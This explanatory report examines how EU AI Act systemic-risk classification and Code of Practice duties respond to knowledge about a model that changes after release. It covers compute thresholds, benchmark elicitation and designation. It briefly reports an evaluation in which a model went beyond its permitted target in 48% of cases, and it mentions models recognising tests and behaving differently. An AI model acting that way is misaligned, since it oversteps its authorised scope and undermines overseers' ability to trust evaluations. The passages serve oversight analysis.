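# Is an AI Model's Legal Risk Classification Fixed at Release or Revised Later?

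## What can change about a model's known dangers after its release?

Governments have begun to regulate the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models as a separate class, through the European Union's 2024 AI Act and laws on "frontier" models in California and other US states. These laws place extra duties on a company because of what its model can do, such as helping someone break into computer networks. Some of those duties apply from the day the company releases the model. Knowledge of the model's abilities is incomplete on that day and keeps changing as long as people use and test the model. This raises the question of which legal consequences change with later knowledge and which stay fixed at release.

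### Models, releases and tests

The AI Act calls an AI model "general-purpose" if it can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and other firms can build it into many systems. Such a model is a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, computers run the model on huge quantities of text and other data and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve its outputs. The number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

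A model is released when the company first lets outsiders use it through an app, a programming interface or downloadable weights. The EU term is "placing on the market", which means first making the model available on the EU market. The company is called the provider in EU law and the developer in US state laws.

A company can count its training compute before release, but it cannot work out the model's abilities from the weights in the same way, so testers run capability evaluations, in which they give the model tasks and score the results. A fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule is called a benchmark. Scores depend heavily on elicitation, the work of drawing out what a model can do. Testers may write better prompts, add tools such as a web browser, give the model a short extra round of training (fine-tuning) or allow it more computing time per task. They also need software, called a scaffold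 or harness, that gives the model the task, runs its tools and keeps track of what has happened so far.

Although passing a test shows that a model has an ability, a model that fails may still have it if the tester did not find how to elicit it. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) notes that METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI models can complete, therefore treats its published numbers as reasonable lower bounds. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, says that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation method is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

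### What moves after the release date

Five things can change what people know about a released model's dangers. The provider may train it further. The model may gain tools or more computing time. Testers may learn to elicit more from it. Rival models may overtake it, and an incident may expose something that the evaluations missed. Only further training changes the model's weights.

A developer can train a model further without changing its name. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, two successive checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) of a model called Mythos Preview. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer checkpoint was the first model to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for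 a model to attack. The institute's initial evaluation describes the older checkpoint. Someone who knew only the name "Mythos Preview" could not tell which checkpoint a given result came from.

Testers learn from incidents what to look for. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, OpenAI built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the public product's safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in none. Customers were already using Sol when OpenAI published that figure. The evaluation measures conduct more than skill, and such conduct is hard to test for in advance because someone first has to imagine the situation that brings it out.

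A model may also surprise people after release if it can recognise when it is being tested, which is called "evaluation awareness". If it behaves differently when it recognises a test, a clean result in the laboratory is weaker evidence of how it will behave outside. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November 2026, reports the company's tests of the model. It records more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra, according to the extracts that the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz gives in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

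### One model, two scores

GPT-6.2 Astra is also an unusually clear case of the same weights producing two very different scores on one benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, a collection of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The games come without instructions. At each step the model receives a grid of coloured cells and a list of legal moves, and it has to work out what the objects are, what the moves do and how to win. The score depends on how many actions the model takes as well as whether it completes the levels. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it. A model scores 100% if it completes every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline.

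In November 2026 ARC Prize published two results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The model scored 100% in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard setup. The run with the perfect score cost about $4,100, compared with $24,200 for the other, so higher spending does not explain the gap.

The setups differ mainly in memory, as ARC Prize explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an article on the previous version of the model. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The adapted setup, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's hidden reasoning available between requests and condenses long histories (compaction). In ARC Prize's view, the standard setup shows how models from different companies compare through the same minimal interface, while the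 adapter shows how well a model performs with the memory features its provider designed for it.

The reasoning effort that users choose also affects the scores of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize tested six levels in each setup, and scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard setup and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon also scored higher with an adapter, at 97.5% compared with 49.8% in the standard setup.

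GPT-6.2 Astra's scores of 100% and 70.3% are both correct, but each is incomplete without the setup used. The ranking of models also depends on the setup. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% by any method, but Faisal puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ahead in the standard setup, at 81.2%.

A benchmark score also needs a date, because the same model can score very differently within weeks. GPT-5.6 Sol got three different results on the public ARC-AGI-3 games in that short a time. In the official setup it scored 13.33%. On 29 July 2026 OpenAI announced, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, that the score rose to 38.3% when it reran the model with retained reasoning and compaction switched on. (The fair comparison is with 13.33%, not the 7.8% cited in press coverage, which Sol scored on a different, semi-private set of games.) In the same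 month a team outside OpenAI got 95.35% out of Sol without changing its weights. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's harness, which has the model write each game's rules as a small program, check the program against what happens on the screen and use it to plan moves. The 95.35% is somewhat inflated, because the team reran any game that scored below 80 at a higher effort setting and kept the better score.

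Which of these numbers to use depends on the purpose. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet said in comments included in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* that general settings any customer can switch on are fair, provided testers report the settings and the cost, but that harnesses made for the benchmark are not. His rule would probably exclude the harness from Zeng and colleagues. The rule makes sense for ranking models, but it is much less helpful for judging how dangerous a released model could become, because people with a harmful project can build whatever harness suits it.

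Sol's 7.8% on the semi-private games was the record until Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, also in July. GPT-6 Astra later raised the standard-setup record to 62.7%. Sol did not have to change to lose its place among the leading models. This matters under EU law, which defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

Later evidence can also lower an estimate. Opus 5's results on Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games similar to those in ARC-AGI-3, suggested a narrower advance than its headline ARC-AGI-3 score did. Opus 5 statistically tied with two other models on Witness and did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Opus 5 was the first of these models that Anthropic developed after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, and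 the pattern would fit training on similar puzzles, though the Witness results cannot show what data Anthropic used.

### What a larger budget buys

Puzzle games are not dangerous in themselves, and one benchmark could be a special case. At the UK AI Security Institute, McFadyen and colleagues tested six models more broadly, on five benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Three of the models were from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, all released between May 2025 and March 2026. The researchers kept the scaffold constant and raised the token budget, which limits how many tokens, or short chunks of text, a model can read and write in one attempt at a task. They set the budget between 5 and 30 million tokens, ten to a thousand times the usual defaults. Each model made five attempts at every task without learning whether its answers were right, and five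 more with that feedback. It could submit multiple answers within an attempt, and a task counted as solved if any of them was correct.

The gains from larger token budgets varied widely across benchmarks. On FrontierMath, which consists of research-level mathematics problems, raising the budget from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million added an average of 11.7 percentage points, plus or minus 11, based on only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert questions from many fields, going from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added 11.9 points, again with a wide margin. That gain was 15.5 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right and 8.3 when it did not. On two software benchmarks and one medical benchmark, the larger budget added only 0.3 to 1.3 points.

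The security results are the most relevant to a model's dangers. McFadyen and colleagues reused earlier data on 71 "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden string of text. All ten models in that data were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens, so the tests did not find the limit of their abilities. These models did learn whether they had succeeded, but a real attacker usually learns that too. Newer models also tended to reach higher scores at large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget may underestimate the abilities of each new generation by more than those of the last.

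More computing time does not always help, even on security tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model, labelled only Model E, ran out of tokens on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, another set of hacking exercises. A much larger token budget brought a negligible improvement, which suggests that Model E was spending its tokens without getting closer to a solution. Testers therefore cannot correct a release-day score by adding a standard allowance for what later testers will find, and have to test the model again.

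Researchers knew by 2023 that a model could become much more capable with little or no further training. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) reviewed techniques including tool use, better prompting and scaffolding, and expressed each gain as the extra training compute needed to match it. Most gains were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Where a technique needed fine-tuning, this typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These figures come from an older generation of models, but the paper's concern about governance is less dated. Many different actors can make these improvements, so the provider does not control all of them.

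### Legal status, risk assessment and public statement

The EU's lawmakers acknowledged in recital 111 of the AI Act that the full range of a model's capabilities "could be better understood after its placing on the market" or once deployers, the organisations that put it to use, interact with it (AI Act Service Desk, *Recital 111*). Recitals are part of an EU law's preamble. They help courts interpret its articles but impose no duties of their own, so recital 111 does not oblige anyone to reassess a model.

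The same recital describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". The count includes work meant to improve the model before deployment, such as the main training run, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. It excludes the computing time a model uses on tasks after release, which McFadyen and colleagues varied. A model can therefore do better in later tests without any change in its training compute.

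New evidence may change a model's legal status, the assessment of its risks or public statements about it, and one of these can change without the others.

A model's legal status is the category a law puts it in. The main example is the AI Act's systemic-risk class, which covers general-purpose models whose providers have extra duties to assess and reduce risk. A model's status changes only by a route the law provides, such as designation, a decision by the European Commission to put a particular model in the class.

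A risk assessment is a judgement about what harm a model could do, based on the evidence available at the time. Companies, regulators and outside testers can each make their own, and they may disagree. In the system card passages that thezvi reproduces, for example, OpenAI concludes that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its "High" thresholds for biological and chemical capabilities and for AI self-improvement. These are OpenAI's own thresholds, and its ratings do not determine whether the model is in the EU's systemic-risk class.

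A system card is a dated public statement on which customers, investors and officials may rely. The company's own assessment can change while the published text stays the same. OpenAI's 48% figure for GPT-5.6 Sol gave anyone assessing the model a reason to reconsider, but it did not change Sol's position under the AI Act or what OpenAI had published at release. Whether a company must correct such a text depends on the law that applies to it.

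## Can a model enter or leave the EU's systemic-risk class after release?

A model can enter the AI Act's systemic-risk class long after its release if its provider trains it further or the European Commission designates it. Leaving the class is harder. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation, but the Act has no equivalent procedure for a model that entered the class through its training compute, even if newer models have far surpassed it.

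### What puts a model in the class

Whether a model belongs to the class depends partly on what other companies have built. Article 3(64) of the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, without specifying a particular skill or test score.

The European Commission's *Article 51* page reproduces Article 51(1) as it stood on 27 July 2026. Under that provision, a model belongs to the systemic-risk class if it meets either of two conditions. Point (a) covers a model with high-impact capabilities, which evaluators are to establish with suitable technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks. Point (b) covers a model that the Commission has found, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, to have equivalent capabilities or impact.

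Training compute is easier to check than benchmark scores. Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, but a provider can try to rebut the presumption. In early 2025, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* put the cost of training at that scale at tens of millions of euros.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how the Commission interprets these articles. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, only the Commission enforces this part of the Act, and it will follow the guidelines when it does. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to investigate providers, order corrective measures and impose fines, as Soares reported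 in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The July 2025 guidelines still appear to be current. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update, dates them to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another, but these dates are probably wrong. The contents it describes match the 2025 text, and the European Commission's publication page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), gives the date as 18 July 2025 and offers no later version. An amending regulation called the Digital Omnibus changed the Act in July 2026, but the consolidated texts of Articles 51 and 52 show no amendments.

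### Notification can come before release

Under Article 52(1), a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the day the model meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a) or the day it becomes known that the model will meet it, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. Companies reserve computing power well in advance, so they can usually tell before training ends whether a model will pass 10^25 FLOP.

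The European Commission therefore expects providers to estimate a model's total training compute before they start the large pre-training run, the long first stage that builds the model's general abilities. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider should notify the Commission at that point. If it is below, the provider should keep tracking the total for as long as it develops the model or keeps it on the market.

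The guidelines offer two methods of estimating. A provider can multiply the number of chips by the time they run in seconds, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieve. For a standard large language model it can instead use the approximation

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is training compute, P is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 13.3 trillion training tokens comes out at about 8×10^24 FLOP, somewhat below the threshold. The estimate must be accurate to within 30%, in the provider's best judgement. That is a wide margin, and the true figure for this model could be as high as 1.04×10^25.

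The compute total covers more than the main training run. If a provider generates 100 pieces of private synthetic data and trains on the best ten, it must count the computing used for all 100. The provider can leave out safety testing, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs it uses to teach a smaller one (distillation). A distilled model may therefore be much more capable than one would expect from its compute total.

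A model above the compute threshold can belong to the systemic-risk class before anyone outside the company has used it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the extra duties begin when the model meets the threshold. This may happen months before release, or well after it if the provider keeps training the model.

### Contesting the presumption

Under Article 52(2), a provider may argue "with its notification" to the European Commission that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. The Commission puts the burden of proof on the provider, which must give evidence "manifestly calling into question" the presumption.

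The most direct argument is that the model is not among the most advanced. The provider can support it with benchmark results or, if the model is still in training, with forecasts of them. The Commission also advises providers to include other facts that affect capability, such as the model's size, training methods and expected use of tools. It will consider how far the training compute exceeds the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so a provider has a better case if its model is just over the threshold than if it is at ten times that level.

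Safeguards do not take a model out of the class. If a model could assist a serious cyberattack but a filter makes it refuse such requests, the Commission regards the filter as a way of managing the risk. The provider can rely on the filter when showing that it meets its duties.

The Commission expects the level of capability that counts as high-impact to rise as models improve, and it asks whether a contested model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification". This timing can work against a provider that notifies early. Suppose a company notifies in January, before training begins, and releases the model in October. On the wording of the guidelines, the Commission would compare it with the leading models of January, even if rivals have overtaken them by October.

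The European Commission has since allowed some flexibility that Article 52 does not mention. In its FAQ on the AI Act, it says that it may consider new information a provider submits after notifying. Its decision may also account for uncertainty in the evidence and set conditions for reassessing the model.

Before rejecting a provider's argument against classification, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and give it a chance to respond. Contesting the classification does not suspend the extra duties. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end when the Commission informs the provider.

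### Later training by the same provider

Companies keep training models after release and often sell the result under a new name. The European Commission considers the result the same model, because it views a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run and including all the provider's later development, before or after release. The compute used for new training therefore adds to the earlier total. A model that was below 10^25 FLOP at release can pass that threshold a year later, and the provider must then notify the Commission.

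The European Commission says it chose this broad rule because it could not find a good boundary between a minor update and a new model. It applies the rule "for now" to give companies legal certainty. Only a new large pre-training run by the provider starts a new model, and the provider must still count the compute used to train any older weights it builds in.

A provider could challenge this reading by arguing that training after release does not count, because Recital 111, as the AI Act Service Desk reproduces it, refers to work done "prior to deployment". The argument looks weak because Article 51(2) sets no cut-off date for the training computation it covers, and a recital cannot add one. Training after the first release also comes before the updated version is deployed. No court has settled the point, though, and a provider slightly over the threshold would have a reason to raise it.

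### A newly discovered capability

The harder case is a model that nobody trains further. Suppose a provider released a model trained with 8×10^24 FLOP, and a year later testers find that it matches the best available models when run with a better harness. Such gains can be large, as GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 scores showed. Does the provider have to notify the Commission, even though the training compute hasn't changed?

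The wording of the Act suggests that the duty to notify the Commission can apply to a model below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Article 52(1) ties the duty to having high-impact capabilities, the condition in Article 51(1)(a). Passing the threshold creates a presumption that a model has them, but Article 51 does not make this the only possible proof. The short summary above the article on the European Commission's page also lists "the compute threshold or high-impact capabilities" as triggers, though the page warns that its summaries have no legal force.

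However, notes 6 and 7 of the European Commission's guidelines recognise only two triggers for notification until a delegated act adds others. (A delegated act is a measure by which the Commission changes specified details of an EU law without a new vote on the whole law.) The triggers are passing the compute threshold and another company's large modification of a model that already has high-impact capabilities. A surprising test result therefore does not trigger notification. The Commission also says it does not expect providers of models below 10^25 FLOP to notify it or comply with the safety and security duties, unless it has designated the model.

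As the Commission now applies the law, a newly discovered capability does not by itself oblige the provider to notify. It is less certain that a court would agree. A judge could apply Article 52(1) as written and hold that two footnotes in non-binding guidelines cannot narrow it. The Commission's approach does have a practical justification. Without an agreed benchmark, a provider would struggle to identify the day its model matched the most advanced ones, and so when its two-week notification period began. A provider that did not notify could also cite the Commission's published answer in its defence.

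The result would be different for a model above the threshold whose provider had persuaded the Commission to take it out of the class. The Commission's acceptance decision requires the provider to notify it again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the Commission turns out to have relied on substantially incomplete or incorrect information. If the decision rested on weak benchmark results and a new harness produces strong ones, the provider would probably have to report them. The same discovery can therefore create a duty for the provider of a model that used 1.1×10^25 FLOP but not for the provider of one that used 8×10^24.

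### Designation by the Commission

Designation fills part of this gap. Under Article 52(4), the Commission may put a model in the class on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement* reports that the panel has 60 members, who serve two-year terms, and that its remit includes model classification. The panel held its second regular meeting on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

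The criteria in Annex XIII go well beyond training compute. Recital 111's examples include the quality or size of the training data, the number of business and other users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. Some of these can change after release while the weights stay the same. A model may gain millions of users, or its provider may connect it to a web browser and a code editor. The European Commission has acknowledged that models below the compute threshold may pose systemic risks through their reach, scalability or scaffolding. Most developments that make a released model look more dangerous could therefore lead to its designation.

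Under Article 52(4), however, the Commission "may" designate a model but does not have to, and the article sets no deadline. The Commission applies the extra duties only from the moment it informs the provider of its decision. On that approach, if testers discover a dangerous capability in March and the Commission designates the model in November, the model is outside the class in between.

The Commission can also designate a model that passed the compute threshold if its provider failed to notify the Commission. The designation applies retroactively from the moment the model passed the threshold, and the provider may face a fine.

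### Changing the criteria

The Commission can also change the rules for all models at once. Article 51(3) requires it to adopt delegated acts when necessary to keep the thresholds in line with the state of the art, and to supplement the benchmarks and indicators. It can also revise the Annex XIII criteria under Article 52(4). The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in the consolidated text of July 2026.

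The Commission could move a released model into the class by delegated act, without any change to the model, most simply by lowering the compute threshold. It might instead adopt a benchmark and presume that any model above a certain score has high-impact capabilities. A new test result could then trigger notification, which would remove the main basis for the Commission's present position on newly discovered capabilities.

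Raising the threshold would remove the presumption against models between the old figure and the new one, but not all of them would necessarily leave the class. A model that matched the most advanced ones would still meet the condition in Article 51(1)(a), and the Commission could designate it. Article 51 does not say how a new threshold would apply to models already on the market, so the delegated act would have to specify this.

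### Leaving the class

The clearest way for a model to leave the systemic-risk class is for the Commission to accept an argument under Article 52(2). But the Commission can reverse its acceptance if the facts change, and it can later designate the model under Annex XIII even if they don't.

A model that the Commission designated under Article 52(4) can leave the class through a reassessment under Article 52(5). The provider can request one starting six months after the decision. It must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation, which could include the release of much stronger models. The Commission must take the request into account but "may decide" whether to reassess. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider can ask again after another six months.

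Models that entered the class through their compute have no equivalent procedure. Article 52(5) applies only to models designated "pursuant to paragraph 4", and providers present the arguments allowed by Article 52(2) with their notification. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists the documents that providers can submit through its secure platform, including notifications and Article 52(5) requests, but no request to remove a compute-classified model that has fallen behind.

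Suppose the Commission designates a model trained with 9×10^24 FLOP because it matches the best available, and another company notifies the Commission of an equally capable model trained with 1.1×10^25. Three years later, both are far behind the best models. The provider of the designated model can ask the Commission to reassess it. The other provider cannot use that procedure, even though its model is no more capable. The procedure is also closed to a provider whose model the Commission designated for failure to notify, since that designation falls under Article 52(1).

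One can reasonably argue that the second company should also have a way out. High-impact capabilities are relative by definition, and a presumption about them should give way when the evidence clearly contradicts it. The European Commission has said that the models in the class "may change over time" as the state of the art moves. Article 52(6) also requires it to publish a list of these models and keep it up to date, which would make more sense if models could be removed.

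But a duty to update a list does not give providers a procedure for getting a model removed. Lawmakers did provide for later reassessment in Article 52(5), but chose to limit it to designated models. The presumption also rests on a compute total that can rise but never fall. Under the present text, the provider of an ageing model classified by its compute seems to have no right to a new decision. It can hope that the threshold is raised or that the Commission acts on its own initiative.

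A provider that contested the classification at the start may be in a better position than one that accepted it, because the Commission's decision on its arguments can include conditions for a future reassessment. A provider that accepted the classification without argument has no such decision. Companies therefore have a reason to present their best arguments with the notification, even if they expect to lose.

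Another odd result is that similar models can face different comparisons depending on when they pass the threshold. A model released in 2025 at 9×10^24 FLOP might pass it through extra training in 2027, and its provider could then contest the presumption by comparing it with the leading models of 2027. The provider of a similar model that had already reached 1.1×10^25 FLOP in 2025 had its chance to contest the presumption then, when the leading models were weaker.

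### When another company does the training

The European Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Ordinary fine-tuning uses much less, and the Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications would reach this threshold.

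If a company modifies a model and neither knows nor can estimate the original model's training compute, it uses a fixed limit instead. If the original is in the systemic-risk class, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP. Otherwise it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3×10^22. The Commission generally treats a model that can generate language as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP. The lower limit makes it much easier for a company to become a provider by modifying such a model.

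If the original model is already in the class and the modification exceeds the one-third limit, the new model is also presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the company that modified it must notify the Commission. The reasoning is that the original provider could not have foreseen the effects of such a large change when it assessed the risks. If the original is outside the class, the new provider must determine whether its own model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Under the guidelines, that total should include the compute used to produce any existing weights it started from.

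### A worked example

The model with 100 billion parameters had used 8×10^24 FLOP by its release. It is a general-purpose model but falls below the compute threshold for the presumption of systemic risk. Someone later trains it on another 5 trillion tokens, which adds 3×10^24 FLOP and brings the total to 1.1×10^25.

If the original provider does the training, this is still the same model. It passes the threshold two-thirds of the way through the new run, after 2×10^24 FLOP. The two-week notification period starts earlier, when the provider knows that the run will take the model past the threshold, usually when it settles the plan. The provider can contest the presumption and might have a fair case, since a total only 10% over the threshold is weak evidence that the model is among the most advanced.

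If an unconnected company downloads the weights and does the same training, the one-third rule applies first. The company has used more than a third of the original model's 8×10^24 FLOP (about 2.67×10^24), so it becomes the provider of a new model. The new model's total includes the compute behind the original weights, which brings it to 1.1×10^25 FLOP. The company therefore has to notify the Commission, while the original model stays at 8×10^24 FLOP and outside the class.

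A slightly smaller run gives a stranger result:

| Who does the later training | Later compute | Total | Result under the guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original provider | 3×10^24 | 1.1×10^25 | The same model enters the class and the provider notifies |
| Another company | 3×10^24 | 1.1×10^25 | The company becomes provider of a new model in the class and notifies |
| Original provider | 2.5×10^24 | 1.05×10^25 | The same model enters the class and the provider notifies |
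| Another company | 2.5×10^24 | 1.05×10^25 | The company stays below the one-third limit and nobody has to notify |

In the last case, the modified model's total training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, but the company that modified it does not count as a provider and the original provider has not changed its own model. This can happen only if the original model used more than 7.5×10^24 FLOP. Below that, any modification large enough to take the total past 10^25 also uses more than a third of the original model's compute. The one-third threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that a smaller modification had changed the model significantly.

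Two details could change these results. If the original model is outside the class, the one-third test counts only compute that directly updates the weights, whereas the 10^25 threshold also counts compute used to generate private synthetic data. If the other company spent 0.5×10^24 of its 3×10^24 FLOP on generating data, only 2.5×10^24 would count towards the one-third limit, and the company would stay below it. The second detail is who controls the weights. If the other company fine-tunes the model through the original provider's programming interface and never receives the weights, the Commission may decide that the original provider made the modification. The training compute would then count towards the original model's total.

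### Models released before August 2025

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Article 111(3) gives providers of models already on the market by then until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission applies this extension to such models throughout their lifecycle. It does not require providers to retrain them or make them unlearn data where, for example, this is impossible for past actions. A provider that relies on this relief must disclose and justify it in its copyright policy and training data summary.

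The extension, combined with the same-model rule, can cover products that look new. If a company released a model in June 2025 and sells a further-trained version under another name in December 2026, the later version may have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission confirms that the transitional period may apply to "a 'release' happening now".

In the worked example, if the original model came out in June 2025 and its provider passed 10^25 FLOP in late 2026, the model would enter the class then, but the extension would apparently give the provider until August 2027 to meet its duties. Those duties should include notification, because Article 111(3) refers to the obligations in the Act generally. Another company whose training created a new model in late 2026 would presumably get no extension, because its model was not on the market before August 2025.

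Outsiders often cannot tell which of these positions a model is in. The Commission notes that establishing whether a release is a new model may require unpublished technical details about training.

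## What must a provider reassess after release under the EU Code of Practice?

A provider with a model in the systemic-risk class must keep assessing the model's risks after release, even if the model's legal status never changes. The AI Act states this duty in general terms. The EU Code of Practice, which providers can choose to sign, is much more specific about when a provider must retest a released model and when it must send a revised assessment to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers.

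### Article 55 and the Code

Article 55(1) of the Act, as reproduced in RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, requires the provider to evaluate its model with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use. Because people use a model after its release, one assessment on release day cannot satisfy this duty permanently. The article sets no timetable for reassessment and lists no events that should prompt it.

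The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) supplies much of this detail. The Commission appointed independent experts, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, to lead the drafting. The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to models in the systemic-risk class. The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) counted 29 signatories in February 2026, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

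Providers that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with Article 55. The Commission and the EU's AI Board have confirmed that the Code adequately covers the article's duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. The duties also bind providers that do not sign, such as Meta, which refused in July 2025. Under the second paragraph of *Article 55*, providers that follow neither the Code nor a European harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

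*AI Act*, by the law firm UGGC Avocats, describes the benefit of signing the Code as a presumption of compliance, which seems too generous. Article 55(2) grants a presumption to providers that follow harmonised standards, and the Code itself says that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The practical benefit is in enforcement, which for signatories will focus on whether they keep to the Code, as *The EU AI Act and General Purpose AI Models*, by the law firm DAC Beachcroft, explains. The AI Office would have an obvious reason to question a signatory that missed an update, but the Commission would presumably still have to show a breach of the Act before fining the company.

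### Tests and monitoring after release

A signatory must write a Safety and Security Framework describing how it assesses and manages systemic risks across its models. The framework must include "trigger points" at which the signatory runs lighter evaluations. Under Measure 1.2, these points can be defined by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, computing time per task or the tools available to the model. For example, a signatory might run automated tests every three months and whenever it gives the model a new tool.

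These lighter tests check whether something needs a closer look, and they do not have to meet the Code's full standards for model evaluations. If the results are worrying, the provider must test more widely or deeply, or repeat the full risk assessment. In a full assessment, the provider identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. It can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate.

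A lighter test can easily miss a newly discovered way of using a model. A provider that repeats the same questions with the same harness will probably get much the same score. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's score in the official ARC-AGI-3 setup would presumably have stayed low even after outsiders found a much better harness. Repeated testing therefore helps most if the provider also updates its methods.

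Measure 1.3 requires a broader review of the framework every 12 months, counting from the model's release, or sooner if the provider has reason to think that the framework no longer works or that staff are not following it. The review covers the provider's procedures and looks 12 months ahead. A provider could conclude that its procedures are sound without retesting every model it sells. However, a material change in one model's capabilities, or a serious incident suggesting that its risks are unacceptable, can trigger an earlier review.

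Under Measure 3.5, a provider must monitor its model from release until it stops offering the model. It must look for information that could show that the risks are unacceptable or that its report to the AI Office needs to change. The Code suggests methods such as collecting user feedback, rewarding people who report flaws, running studies with outside researchers, and searching public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. If the provider also sells products built on the model, such as a chatbot, it must monitor the model in those products too.

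The provider must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators need the latter because a filter that blocks dangerous requests can hide what the model can do. The provider may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission, or retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's conditions. It normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

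The AI Office has since put more emphasis on this part of the Code. At a meeting with signatories on 17 July 2026, it explained how analysing a model's real use can add to evidence from pre-release tests, according to CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Its first formal information requests, in late August, included questions about monitoring, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

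Monitoring might lead a provider to put its model in a higher tier of its own framework, but every model covered by this chapter is already in the systemic-risk class. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, a German trade article on the July meeting, confuses the provider's assessment with the model's legal status when it suggests that unexpected use could move a model into another risk category and so change its duties.

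Monitoring is harder when people can download the weights and run the model on their own computers. The provider can still search forums and talk to researchers, but it does not see each request. Monitoring, as the Code defines it, also ends when the provider retires the model from the market, although downloaded copies may remain in use for years.

### How much room to leave for error

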